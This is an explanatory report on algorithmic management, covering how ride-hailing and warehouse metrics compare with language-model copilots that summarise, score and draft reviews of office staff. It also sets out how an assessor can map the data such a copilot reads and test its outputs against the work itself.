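# Language model copilots and the algorithmic management of knowledge workers

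## What algorithmic management is and how to recognise it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, fully or in part, what managers do: assign, direct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. Researchers first used the term for ride-hailing apps and later for warehouses, factories and shops. Algorithmic management now matters in offices too, because employers have begun to give staff AI assistants, which vendors often call "copilots". These are language models built into office software that can read a person's work records and write text about them.

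A knowledge worker is someone whose main output is information or judgement, such as an engineer, analyst, lawyer or administrator. Most have had a manager who judged them over months, from conversations and finished work. A language model assistant can now give that manager a summary of each person's week, a score and a first draft of the performance review. Whether an office run this way comes to resemble a ride-hailing platform or a warehouse depends a good deal on how the employer sets it up. Knowing in some detail how those workplaces manage drivers and warehouse staff helps in judging the resemblance.

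### From ride-hailing to ordinary workplaces

The term "algorithmic management" comes from Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, a study of the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft. They interviewed 21 drivers in 13 US cities and 12 passengers, and read driver forums and company blog posts. They define the term as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" together with the institutional arrangements around the software. The second part is easy to overlook but probably matters more, because a star rating affects a driver only when the company sets a minimum and cuts off drivers who fall below it.

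Lee and colleagues linked three features of the apps to three jobs of a human manager. The apps assigned work by automatically matching drivers to passengers, informed drivers through a live map of high-price areas, and evaluated them by their passenger ratings and the share of ride requests they accepted. This let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Many drivers valued the freedom to choose their own hours.

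Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, traces the idea from platforms to ordinary employers and sorts systems by how large a role they leave for human managers. In a "conditional" system, managers step in when the software prompts them. A "high" system runs without needing them, and in a "full" system they cannot intervene. Most known cases are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare example of the high level. By this scheme, a review that a model drafts and a manager signs is still conditional algorithmic management.

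Wood also warned that research outside the platforms came mostly from warehouses, with a handful of studies in manufacturing and retail, and that scholars tended to generalise from single cases. Applying the concept to office work therefore means reasoning by analogy, at least at first. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (2026), a literature review by the EU agency for working conditions, counts simple rule-based tools as algorithmic management alongside self-learning ones, so a spreadsheet formula that flags everyone who closed fewer than 20 cases last week would qualify.

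### Six mechanisms of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) provides the most widely used classification of what such systems do. It builds on Richard Edwards's older account of workplace control, which held that employers direct work, evaluate it and discipline the people doing it. The paper identifies two mechanisms under each of these three headings.

| Task | Mechanism | What the employer uses software to do | An example from the review |
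|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Show only some information and allow only some actions | Food-delivery platforms limited which shifts and orders couriers could see |
| Direction | Recommending | Suggest the choice the employer prefers | A retail technology company mined its buyers' past decisions to suggest what to stock |
| Evaluation | Recording | Collect and report detailed behaviour, often in real time | Klick Health, a Canadian consulting firm, computed average task times and alerted managers when projects seemed to be slipping |
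| Evaluation | Rating | Calculate a measure of performance, or predict future performance | One company gave each contractor a single score built from manager, peer and client ratings and from compliance with budgets and deadlines |
| Discipline | Replacing | Remove low performers quickly or automatically and bring in substitutes | The freelance platform Upwork closed accounts of people who kept bidding and never won work |
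| Discipline | Rewarding | Give high performers more work, pay or opportunity, sometimes at once | One employer turned sales into a basketball game on large office screens |

Several of these examples come from offices, and all of them predate the current assistants.

According to Kellogg and colleagues, algorithmic management differs from the assembly line or the rule book because the newer systems can take in far more kinds of data, respond instantly, interact with many parties at once and remain opaque. The systems are opaque because companies keep their methods secret, most workers lack the technical training to follow them, and even specialists cannot understand some machine-learning models. The review draws on a tradition that treats the interests of employer and worker as opposed, and it lists mechanisms without measuring how common each one is. It also includes milder cases, such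 as a digital marketing agency where managers reduced stress and encouraged learning by working on their relationships with the staff being measured.

### Ratings and deactivation at Uber

Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), a driver can lose access to part or all of the platform when their average rating falls below the minimum for their city. In the United States, the average covers the last 500 rider ratings. Uber (2023) gave the minimum for Minneapolis–St Paul as 4.5 out of 5.

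If every other rider gives five stars, a driver needs 63 one-star ratings out of 500, or about one ride in eight, to drop below an average of 4.5. But a driver also falls below 4.5 if 251 riders give four stars and the other 249 give five. A driver can therefore lose access to work because just over half of riders gave four out of five, which is a good score on most scales.

The rating is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the performance an employer cares about, in this case good driving and service. Drivers told Lee and colleagues that it also reflected traffic, high prices, GPS errors and the mood of drunk or late passengers. Ratings also made passengers feel safer, and one driver who wanted all fives kept a tray of candy in the car. Drivers rated below 4.7 feared losing the work, while those safely above the cut-off often stopped caring about small changes.

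The acceptance rate was cruder because it counted every refusal the same. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request. Some women refused male passengers without profile pictures at night, for safety, and took the same penalty as anyone else. Drivers who emailed the company to explain a refusal often got no reply.

That was a decade ago, and the procedure has changed. According to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), the company warns drivers where possible, removes low ratings caused by things outside their control, and has a person review each appeal made through an in-app centre. In Colorado, drivers have 30 days to appeal and Uber normally has 14 to answer. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for how often reviewers restore accounts, so it doesn't show how well appeals work.

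Platforms across the industry still keep other parts of the system secret. Human Rights Watch (2025) examined seven large US platforms, including Uber, and found that six used opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

### Rate and idle time at Amazon

Warehouse staff are closer to office staff than most drivers are, because they are employees with a supervisor in the building. The best detailed source on them is *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon fulfilment centres, where workers store, pick and pack orders. Over two years, from 2020 to 2022, Cheon followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 centres in 12 US states, for 81 minutes on average. She interviewed no managers and had no access to the warehouse floor, and all her interviewees came from the online forums, where people with grievances may well gather. The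 study is therefore strong on how the system affects workers, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Amazon punishes them.

The central number is the *rate*, the count of tasks a worker finishes per hour. According to forum posts, the standard for a newly hired picker is just over 200 items an hour (one every 18 seconds), rising to 420 in peak season (one every eight or nine seconds). Each worker logs in by scanning a badge, and the scanner then times the gap between one item and the next ("scan to scan"). The system logs "time off task" when the gap passes a threshold, which interviewees variously put at two to five minutes. One said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Another recalled that a worker who reached 99.6% of the required rate counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted their excuse.

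Scanners miss a good deal of real work, which workers call "indirect" labour, such as restocking stations, clearing empty containers and training newcomers. One interviewee who trained colleagues had to enter a code by hand because she appeared on the computer to be doing nothing. Conveyor breakdowns and sudden log-outs also made workers' figures worse.

The finding most relevant to offices is that managers fill these gaps. A worker with unexplained idle time has to "bridge" it by accounting for it to a manager, who can clear the record or issue a warning. Workers who got on well with their managers found this easier. Some workers also reported that managers edited the records to improve their own figures. Managers corrected errors for some workers and made things worse for others, and Cheon and Erickson conclude that the manager, whom they describe as a "context prober", was the main source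 of unpredictability in the workers' lives.

The workers were gaming the system, which means raising a measured number without doing the work it was meant to measure. One man with ten identical books to shelve would scan the same copy and the same shelf ten times, then put the whole pile in at once, so his recorded speed was false. Others logged out for five minutes so that the software would give a long walking route to somebody else. A friend at the next station might scan an item for a worker who had gone to the toilet. Most of these tricks kept the rate high, so Cheon and Erickson read them as a mixture of resistance and consent, in which workers fought the tracking but accepted the target.

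### Surveillance and metric fixation

Both cases involve two separate complaints, surveillance and metric fixation. Surveillance at work is the systematic recording of what identifiable people do, by or for someone with power over them. Metric fixation is managing so heavily by a proxy that people try to improve the number and neglect the work it was meant to measure.

An employer can monitor workers closely without giving them a number to chase. A bank that stores every message its traders send, in case of a fraud inquiry, does this if nobody counts the messages. Workers can also chase a number without being monitored. A law firm that promotes people on the billable hours they report themselves may watch nobody, and its lawyers may still stretch a two-hour task to four. People can want to hit a number even when no software is involved. Cheon and Erickson borrow the idea of "work games" from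 the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory that paid by the piece and became absorbed in beating the quota although nobody was pushing him.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Deleting old chat logs, for example, does not fix a bad target. But the two problems overlap in secondary use, which is using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Kellogg and colleagues describe hotel and restaurant managers who used customers' online reviews to monitor their own staff. In an office, secondary use is likely to mean judging performance from records that exist for security or convenience.

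### Five features to look for in an office

The two cases suggest five things to check. The table's Uber column is based on the company's own policies and on Lee and colleagues, and its Amazon column is based on Cheon and Erickson.

| Feature | Uber | Amazon warehouses | Question to ask in an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous measurement of individuals | Riders rate trips; the app logs refusals | Scanners time the gap between items | Does the software keep a running record on each named person? |
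| Numerical targets | A minimum rating for each city | Items per hour | Is there a figure people must reach, written down or not? |
| Consequences tied to the numbers | Loss of access to work | Warnings, up to dismissal | Does the figure affect pay, promotion or dismissal? |
| Opacity | Drivers know only the outline of how the app assigns rides | Some staff learned of the tracking by accident | Could an employee explain how their own figure came about? |
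| No effective appeal | Unanswered emails in 2015; formal review by a person in 2026 | Depends on the manager | Can anyone overturn the result, and do they ever? |

These features vary in degree, and ordinary management has always had some of them. A salesperson on commission has a target and faces consequences, but usually knows the formula and can argue about a disputed sale. A job closely resembles platform or warehouse work when most of the features appear together. If an assessor could check only one, the best choice would be whether the figure affects anyone's pay or job. If it doesn't, it gives the employer little control, though workers may not believe that it has no effect, and the employer can attach consequences later.

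The Amazon workers came to understand their metrics quite well, with help from online forums, but this mostly helped them game the system and did not give them a say in the target. Companies have a real reason for some opacity, since people can game a formula they know, but workers who cannot see how a number was calculated cannot spot a mistake in it.

The fifth feature needs the most care, because workers at both companies have someone to turn to. The test is whether they can get meaningful human review, which means review by a person with the information, time and authority to overrule the system. An Amazon manager has the authority to clear a worker's idle time, but whether the manager has the time, or a reason to believe the worker, varies between warehouses.

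### What an AI assistant adds

Employers monitored office workers before language models existed. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) lists badge swipes, emails, browsing histories and keystrokes among the things employers now scan, and argues that digital labour platforms made many such practices normal. By 2020, Kellogg and colleagues had already cited software that read email and chat to estimate employees' mood, productivity and likelihood of quitting. Language model assistants add the ability to write fluent prose about any employee, on request and at very little cost. Three of their functions matter for management.

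A copilot can write an *activity summary* of what a person or team did over a period, drawn from messages, meetings, files and logs. Of the six mechanisms, this is recording. It can produce an *output score*, a number or grade for a person's work, which is rating. It can also write a *drafted review*, a performance evaluation that a manager then edits or signs. This is a form of rating too, and it is also part of discipline because reviews commonly influence raises, promotions and dismissals. The same software may also assign or suggest tasks, but these three functions are the ones used to judge people.

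Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, makes a reasonable case for using language models in employee evaluations. Conventional metrics leave out mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions, so people who add value in those ways risk a poor evaluation. Language models could take account of peer feedback, team climate and the quality of communication, which older text-analysis software handled badly. Konjen adds that employees would need a way to challenge the result. The paper is conceptual and does not test these claims.

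But the same ability also lets employers measure things they previously could not. The warehouse trainer suffered because the scanner could not record her teaching. An employer that used a model to analyse transcripts of her training sessions might give her credit for them. It might also use the model to grade her patience, and she would then teach with that grade in mind. The outcome in an office depends partly on whether the model interprets the record accurately and partly on what the employer does with the text.

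### An example: a 400-person insurer

We use an invented firm to make the choices easier to follow. It sells home and business insurance and employs 400 people: 160 claims handlers, 70 underwriters (who decide which risks to insure and at what price), 60 software and data staff, and 110 people in legal, finance, sales support and administration. Forty of the 400 are managers, each with nine people reporting to them. Most staff work in Germany, where they have a works council, a body elected by employees that must by law be consulted on some decisions and agree to others. The firm also has smaller offices in the United Kingdom and the United States.

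The firm buys an AI assistant to help staff write letters and find documents. Six months later it switches on the three management functions.

- Every Monday each manager receives an activity summary for each of their nine people, drawn from email, chat, calendars, meeting transcripts, documents and the claims system. For the 360 staff who are not managers, that comes to 18,720 summaries a year.
- Every month the assistant gives each person an output score from 0 to 100. Claims handlers have a target of 75. They can see their score but not the formula, which relies heavily on the number of claims closed and the speed of replies.
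- Twice a year the assistant drafts a review with a proposed grade from 1 (lowest) to 5. The manager can change anything before signing. The grade sets the bonus, and two grades of 1 in a row start a dismissal procedure. Employees may attach a comment, which nobody has a duty to answer.

The system as described has all five features, but how it works in practice depends a lot on details that the description omits, such as whether managers rewrite the drafts and whether the score tracks good claims handling at all.

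For example, a claims handler might spend a third of her week training two new colleagues. She closes fewer claims than her peers and scores 61. The Monday summaries may mention the training, since the sessions are in her calendar and the transcripts, but the score doesn't count it. In June her manager has nine draft reviews to sign, and hers proposes a rating of 2.

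## Tracing what the assistant records and who can see it

The claims handler can argue against her proposed rating of 2 only if somebody can tell her which records the assistant read and who has seen the result. A data map shows both in a table that traces one output back through every place the data has been and lists who can read the data at each point. It works best for one real output about one real person, such as this handler's Monday summary, because a diagram of the whole system tends to leave out unusual routes the data takes.

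### How to draw the map

The easiest way is to start from the finished text and work backwards. The table gives the stages in the order the data travels.

| Stage | What to write down | The handler's Monday summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each record the assistant can read, and why it exists | Email, chat, calendar, meeting transcripts, documents, the claims system |
| Retrieval | How the software finds relevant records, and with whose permissions | A search that includes her own mailbox |
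| The model's text | The instructions the model gets, and whether it may judge people | A few paragraphs on her week, perhaps with links to the records |
| Storage | Where each copy sits, and when the firm deletes it | Her manager's inbox, the assistant's history, the audit log, anything pasted into her review |
| Readers | Everyone who can open each copy | Her manager, administrators, HR, investigators, outside suppliers |

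For the insurer's software staff, the sources would also include code and colleagues' comments on it. People tend to forget that prompts, the questions staff type to the assistant, are also a source. If a handler asks it to explain a policy clause she ought to know, or to help with a complaint to the works council, her request is recorded.

Retrieval relies on an index, a searchable catalogue of the firm's content that the software builds before anyone asks a question. When a manager asks something, the software searches the index for passages that seem relevant and passes them to the language model with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, so the answer depends on what the search found.

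It also depends on whose permissions the search uses. According to Microsoft's privacy guidance, Copilot shows users only material they already have permission to view. A manager at the insurer can't normally open a handler's mailbox, so under this rule the assistant could summarise only the emails the manager had also received. But the insurer's Monday summaries draw on the handler's email generally, so somebody must have given the summary tool wider access than the managers have. An assessor should find out who approved that.

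Once the map is finished, it is worth asking an administrator to pull one volunteer's records for one week to find anything the map missed.

### What Copilot reads and keeps

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful product to practise on because its documentation is public and fairly detailed. The documentation describes how Microsoft designed the product, but it is not an independent test.

Copilot reads a firm's emails, chats, documents, calendars, meetings and contacts. It can also reach other companies' software, such as the insurer's claims system, but only if the employer connects it. Microsoft has revised its guidance since the 2024 version, but *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, a short note on the revision from Collab365 Spaces, describes much the same rules on access and storage.

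The permission rule protects files only if their permissions are set correctly. Suppose someone at the insurer shared a folder of salary notes with the whole company in 2019, and for years nobody found it because nobody knew where to look. An employee who asks the assistant about pay might get an answer drawn from that folder. Collab365 Spaces therefore treats a review of old sharing settings as part of introducing Copilot.

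Copilot stores each prompt and response, along with citations to the material behind the response. Administrators can search these through Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, and decide how long to keep them. According to Microsoft's page on auditing, the record can also include retained versions of the files a response referred to and any files the user uploaded. Microsoft says administrators of Copilot Cowork, a related product, can display the text of prompts and responses as well as the fact that someone sent them.

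Employees can delete their own Copilot history, but the firm's retention policy determines what the compliance tools keep, so copies of a deleted prompt may remain.

### Named people, groups and the minimum size

Microsoft also sells Viva Insights, which measures work patterns from mail, meetings, calls and chats. Together, Copilot and Viva Insights give an employer several views of its staff that differ a lot in how much they reveal about one person.

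| View | What it contains | Does it name people? | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance search and audit | Prompts, responses and the files behind them | Yes | How long the firm keeps them |
| Copilot usage reports | Prompts sent, active days and last use, per person | Not by default | Reveal the names |
| Copilot Dashboard | Copilot use by group | No, groups only | Lower the minimum group size from 10 to 5 |
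| Viva Insights analyst queries | Measures of mail, meetings, calls and chats, one row per person | No, but each row is one person | Offer an opt-out; hide sensitive words and domains |

Usage reports are the records most likely to become targets for staff. Microsoft's report on Copilot Chat counts each person's prompts over periods from 7 to 180 days, and in October 2025 Microsoft added similar counts for staff with full Copilot licences. An employer keen on AI might well ask why someone sent only four prompts in a month. Microsoft hides user names in these reports by default, but an administrator can reveal them by ticking a box in the settings. The audit log records the display of identifiable information, so a staff representative can ask for that entry to find out whether anyone has looked.

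The main protection for group figures is the minimum group size. Microsoft's *What’s new in Viva Insights* gives a default of 10 for the Copilot Dashboard, which an administrator can lower to 5. At the insurer, every manager has nine people, so the default hides figures for single teams. If an administrator lowers the minimum to nine or below, figures for all 40 teams become visible, and people outside the IT department may not notice the change.

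A minimum group size also doesn't prevent someone from working out one person's usage by subtraction. Suppose a group of six averages 15 prompts per person a week, or 90 in total, and the same group without one member averages 12, or 60 in total. The missing person sent 30 prompts, and both groups meet a minimum size of five.

The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds small random errors to published figures so that including or leaving out one person makes almost no difference. Microsoft promises this for the metrics that Viva shows managers, and says individuals "can never be identified" from them. It also promises that only the employee can see their personal insights. An assessor should ask which screens the promise of differential privacy covers, since the same employer may be using several.

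Analysts get more detail than managers. According to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, analysts' queries can return one row per person with the name removed. If the row also includes job title and office, an analyst can easily identify the only lawyer in the London branch. An administrator can let employees opt out of having their behaviour appear in these rows, but the opt-out does not cover data on their use of Copilot. Administrators can also have the software hide email subject lines and meeting titles that contain words they list as sensitive. Without such a list, analysts may see meeting titles such as "occupational health".

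None of these settings applies once a manager copies the text elsewhere. The insurer's signed reviews go into its performance-management suite, the software where HR keeps goals, reviews and grades, so the map needs separate rows for that suite. The main thing to check there is how long reviews are kept. If the firm deletes chats after 90 days but keeps reviews for as long as someone works there, a sentence based on a chat message will remain in the review after the message is gone. The handler's file could then contain a criticism that nobody can check, including the manager who signed it.

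### What language models add to older monitoring

Besides badge swipes and keystrokes, employers can monitor workers' location, the length and content of their phone calls, and their tone of voice with customers, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 55% of US firms said they monitored the content of workers' communications.

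Most of these tools count things someone chose in advance. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a pharmacist whose employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in her evaluations why she took so long. She often worked through interpreters for patients who spoke little English, and a timer records the extra minutes this takes but not that an interpreter was involved.

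A language model could read her appointment notes and find the interpreter, but it could read everybody else's notes too. People could always read text, and the same story mentions college administrators who read an adjunct professor's comments on students' essays. But people read slowly. If reading one person's weekly messages takes an hour, the insurer would need nine full-time readers for its 360 non-managers. Few employers would pay for that, so the expense protected staff, though nobody had planned it.

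Older software produces the reports its designers built, but with an assistant, a manager can ask on a whim who has been slow to reply since the reorganisation, or who seems to be in touch with the works council most often. Nobody decided beforehand to collect that information, so it won't appear in any list of what the system monitors.

Models can also infer things that nobody wrote down. In late 2024, Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, could analyse what participants said to "infer emotions, make evaluations, discuss personal traits", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024). Administrators could block this for chosen groups of users. Microsoft extended the block to all users in March 2026, and Copilot now does not identify even who made the most positive contribution to a meeting, according to Office 365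 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026).

Microsoft made this significant restriction even though some customers presumably liked the feature. Its effect is limited because a manager can still download a Teams transcript and paste it into a different model. The change is also a reason to date the map, since an assessor who checked Copilot in January 2026 and again in April would have found different behaviour even if the employer hadn't changed any settings.

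### A recap, a question and a ranking

Almost any office record could slide into surveillance. Three uses of an assistant show roughly where the line falls.

A meeting recap sent to everyone who attended is a work record. It is mainly about the meeting, and the people it describes can read it and object to mistakes. In Teams, the organiser chooses who gets the recording, transcript and AI recap. The default that Microsoft (2024) announced is everyone, but a manager who organises a meeting can restrict them to organisers or specific people and so keep a private account of what their staff said.

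The recap's format also affects how easily a manager can track individuals. Chris Menard Training's *New Microsoft Teams Meeting Recap Features with Copilot* lists a speaker summary, which breaks the meeting down by what each person said, and an executive report rewritten for leadership. A single speaker summary is fairly harmless, but a manager who keeps them from 40 meetings has a record of what each person said across those meetings.

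Keeping less data can have a drawback for the people in the meeting. Microsoft scheduled a version of the recap for October 2026 that works without saving a transcript. This removes the most detailed record of who said what, but anyone misquoted in the recap then has no transcript to check it against.

A manager who asks the assistant what one employee did this month is a harder case. Under Copilot's permission rule, the answer uses only material the manager could already open, and managers have always been entitled to ask what people are working on. But compiling the answer used to take an afternoon, so managers did it when they had a reason. Asking once before a one-to-one meeting, and showing the employee the answer, is still close to ordinary management. The insurer's version is surveillance because it covers 360 people every Monday, whether or not anyone has a reason to ask.

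Many cases fall in between, such as a manager who asks the assistant only about the person who has just filed a complaint. The audit log stores managers' prompts as well as everyone else's, so an investigator can find out who asked about whom, provided the firm keeps the log long enough and lets someone independent read it.

A stored ranking crosses the line because it compares named people, is made for someone with power over them, and stays available for later decisions about pay or redundancy. In an account of introducing Copilot to its own staff, Microsoft (2024) acknowledged that the assistant might, if prompted, summarise and rank employees' performance during a meeting. Microsoft's German works council had objected to answers that appeared to evaluate individuals or drew conclusions about them without supporting data. The council then agreed to tolerate Copilot under restrictions while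 it reviewed the product. Microsoft said such rankings fell outside its own AI principles and that its engineers worked with the councils on the problem.

Two features of the technology make rankings hard to avoid. First, an assistant that saves its responses stores any ranking it produces, even if the manager asked for it only out of curiosity. Second, an employer that keeps scores effectively has a ranking already. The insurer never asked its assistant to rank anybody, but anyone with access to the monthly output scores can do so by sorting the column.

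### Training AI on employees' work

So far, employers have used the data mostly to manage people. A newer reason to collect it is to build AI that can do the work.

In April 2026 Meta told US employees that it would install software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, citing Reuters). The software would run on a set list of work apps and websites. Meta wanted examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus, to train AI agents that carry out office tasks. It said it would not use the data for anything else. Fox News reported a more specific assurance that the data would not be used in performance reviews and that managers would not have access to it.

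At first, Meta employees could not opt out of the tracking. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Meta was preparing to cut up to a fifth of its workforce at the time. In June, the company let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks.

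Then a Meta engineer discovered that employees across the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported, citing an internal security notice, that 45,000 tables were exposed, including full prompts, private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the company paused the programme the same month. By September Meta had neither restarted nor cancelled it, and had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

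Meta may have been sincere in its promise about managers, but the promise failed because of how someone had set up the access. A data map should therefore record who can open each copy as well as who is supposed to.

Microsoft says it does not use customers' prompts, responses or work data to train foundation models, the general-purpose models behind assistants like Copilot. This commitment applies only to Microsoft, so an employer could still train its own model on its staff's files, as far as each country's law allows.

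Cullen and colleagues explain why workers might object to being recorded even if the data never leaked. Expertise used to be only in workers' heads, so a firm had to keep paying them to use it. With detailed records of how skilled workers do the job, the firm can train a model and own part of that expertise. In customer service, for example, AI suppliers often ask a company for recordings of its top performers.

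Cullen and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,039 employed people in the United States. Everyone watched a short video about what AI can do at work, and a randomly chosen group also learned from it that employers can use monitoring data to train AI systems. Among participants who had useful work information in private messages or their own AI prompt history, the informed group was 6.38% less willing to share any of it with their employer. Informed workers were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on individual monitoring.

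These effects are modest, and most concern what people say they would do. Many participants earn extra money from surveys, and on a measure closer to actual behaviour, the informed group was less willing to let anyone train an AI survey-taker on the answers they had just given.

The paper also contains a formal two-period model. In the first period, workers decide how much knowledge, *k*₁, to reveal. The firm trains an AI on this knowledge, and in the second period the AI can produce output worth α(*k*₁) even if a job is unfilled. The more the workers reveal, the less the firm needs them when they next negotiate pay. Workers who expect this withhold knowledge, which lowers current output and makes the AI worse. Under some conditions, the firm ends up worse off than if it had committed not to train on their data.

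The most popular remedy among the informed workers, favoured by 70%, was a right for each person to sell their own data. In the model, this can backfire because one worker's data can substitute for another's. In an invented example, an AI trained on the files of either of two underwriters at the insurer is worth €80,000 to the firm, and an AI trained on both is worth €100,000. If one underwriter has already agreed to sell, the other's refusal costs the firm only €20,000, so if they bargain separately, they have €40,000 to bargain over between them. If the AI would learn exactly the same things from either one's files, each refusal costs the firm nothing and neither underwriter gets paid.

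If the two own the data jointly, a refusal costs the firm the full €100,000. Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership leaves both the firm and its workers better off than they would be without AI. The result comes from a preliminary draft, and the model leaves out disagreements within the group, such as those that would surely arise between a star underwriter and a mediocre one.

The part about holding back seems most useful to an assessor now. Underwriters write file notes so that colleagues can follow their reasoning on an unusual risk. If they expect the firm to grade the notes or train a model on them, they may write less, which would also make the file less useful to the next person who opens it.

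### Data that leaves the firm

Data can also go to companies the employee has never heard of. According to ABC News, researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California at Berkeley found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. An employer that bought such a program to check attendance might not know about the sharing either.

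Data can also leave Copilot, though Microsoft documents how. It can leave Microsoft's protected service when staff use plugins, which are add-ons from other suppliers. If the employer allows web search, Copilot also sends queries to the search engine Bing, without the user's identity attached. A query is usually a few words based on the prompt or on work data, and at an insurer those words could include a claimant's name.

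The map therefore needs a row for each outside company, stating what data it receives and what its contract allows it to pass on. Undisclosed sharing won't appear in a contract, so it is sensible to have a technician check where monitoring software sends data before the firm installs it on 400 computers.

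## Testing summaries and scores against the work itself

A data map can show which records went into the claims handler's score of 61, but not whether 61 is a fair measure of her work. That depends on whether the score is *valid*, meaning it tracks the performance the employer cares about, and *reliable*, meaning the same work gets about the same score each time. Reliability is much easier to achieve. For example, a score based on the length of each handler's surname would be the same every month, but it would not track performance.

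### Work that never enters the record

Some skilled work leaves no record, or a misleading one. A long phone call with a distressed customer may appear only as a gap between emails. An underwriter might spend a morning working out why a warehouse is a bad risk and then write a two-line refusal. If the warehouse burns down next year, another insurer bears the loss, and nobody credits the underwriter for declining it.

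Mentoring is particularly easy to leave out of a score. *No Silver Bullets* (2025), a study of how long software teams take to finish tickets, notes that tickets may not capture mentoring, pair programming or planning, and that one developer sometimes logs the work of several. *Invisible Labor* (2025) traces the idea of invisible work to Arlene Daniels, who described it in 1987 as highly gendered. If women at the insurer do more of the training and organising, a score that omits this work will disadvantage them even if the model is given no names.

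Suppose the claims handler normally closes 100 claims a month, but now spends 30% of her time training two colleagues and closes 70. If each trainee closes ten more claims than they would have alone, the firm closes ten fewer claims this month and will soon have two better handlers. Her own total falls by 30, and the extra 20 claims are counted in the trainees' totals.

Activity counts can also rise while people are struggling. According to *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring developers' productivity, the number of code changes submitted per Microsoft developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020. In the same period, 78% of developers reported feeling burned out.

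All of this skews a summary even if the model makes no mistakes. To measure what is missing, an employer can ask a few volunteers in each job to log their work for two weeks and then mark which entries left a trace in the sources on the data map. If a third of a handler's hours left no trace, a better model won't fill that gap.

### What summaries leave out

A model can also omit things that are in the record. Omissions are hard to notice because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves nothing in the text to inspect. Every sentence of a Monday summary could be true and linked to its source, and the summary could still leave out the most important thing the handler did. Checking the links can find invented statements but not omissions, so a tester has to start from the record.

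Some of the clearest counts of what summaries leave out come from medicine. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026), two doctors reviewed model-written summaries of 25 hospital stays, using software that flagged facts that might be missing. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. Hospital notes are denser than office email, so the number won't carry over to office work, but the summaries had these omissions even though professionals had written the records with care.

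In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise debates in the European Parliament. The models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented people who spoke languages other than English less faithfully. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but speakers of other languages were still represented less faithfully.

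Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also had success with smaller steps in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*. Their software extracts and scores individual facts before writing the summary, which cut omissions and invented content by about two points on a five-point severity scale. An employer can therefore reasonably ask a vendor whether its product summarises a whole week in one pass.

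The insurer could run its own test with 20 volunteers. Before seeing the Monday summary, each writes down the five things from that week that their manager most needs to know. The tester counts how many of the 100 items appear in the summaries and how many of the missing ones were in the record. Most of the insurer's staff work in Germany, so it should compare weeks when volunteers worked mainly in German with weeks when they worked mainly in English.

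### Blind ratings by people who know the work

Scores need a different benchmark. The best available is the judgement of people who know the job and haven't seen the score. At the insurer, two experienced handlers from another team could each grade the same 100 closed claims with the names removed. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take them about 67 hours between them.

But grading files misses the same work that the record misses, such as training a colleague. The firm also needs ratings of each person's overall contribution from people who have worked with them. These raters will know whom they are rating, but they should still not see the score, because it could easily bias their ratings towards it.

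Firms already have past performance reviews, but these may be too positive to test a score against, because people soften what they write when the subject will read it. In *Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026), online participants graded short essays from 1 to 5 and commented on them. Comments meant for the writer of an essay graded 2 were about as positive as confidential comments on an essay graded 3. Ratings used to test a score should therefore be confidential.

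Employers probably skip this step because of its cost. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade image captions written by 208 online workers. Grading them with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cost $11.67. But an employer that spends nothing on human ratings cannot know how good the model's grades are.

### Correlation, severity and kappa

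Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the pairs of ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

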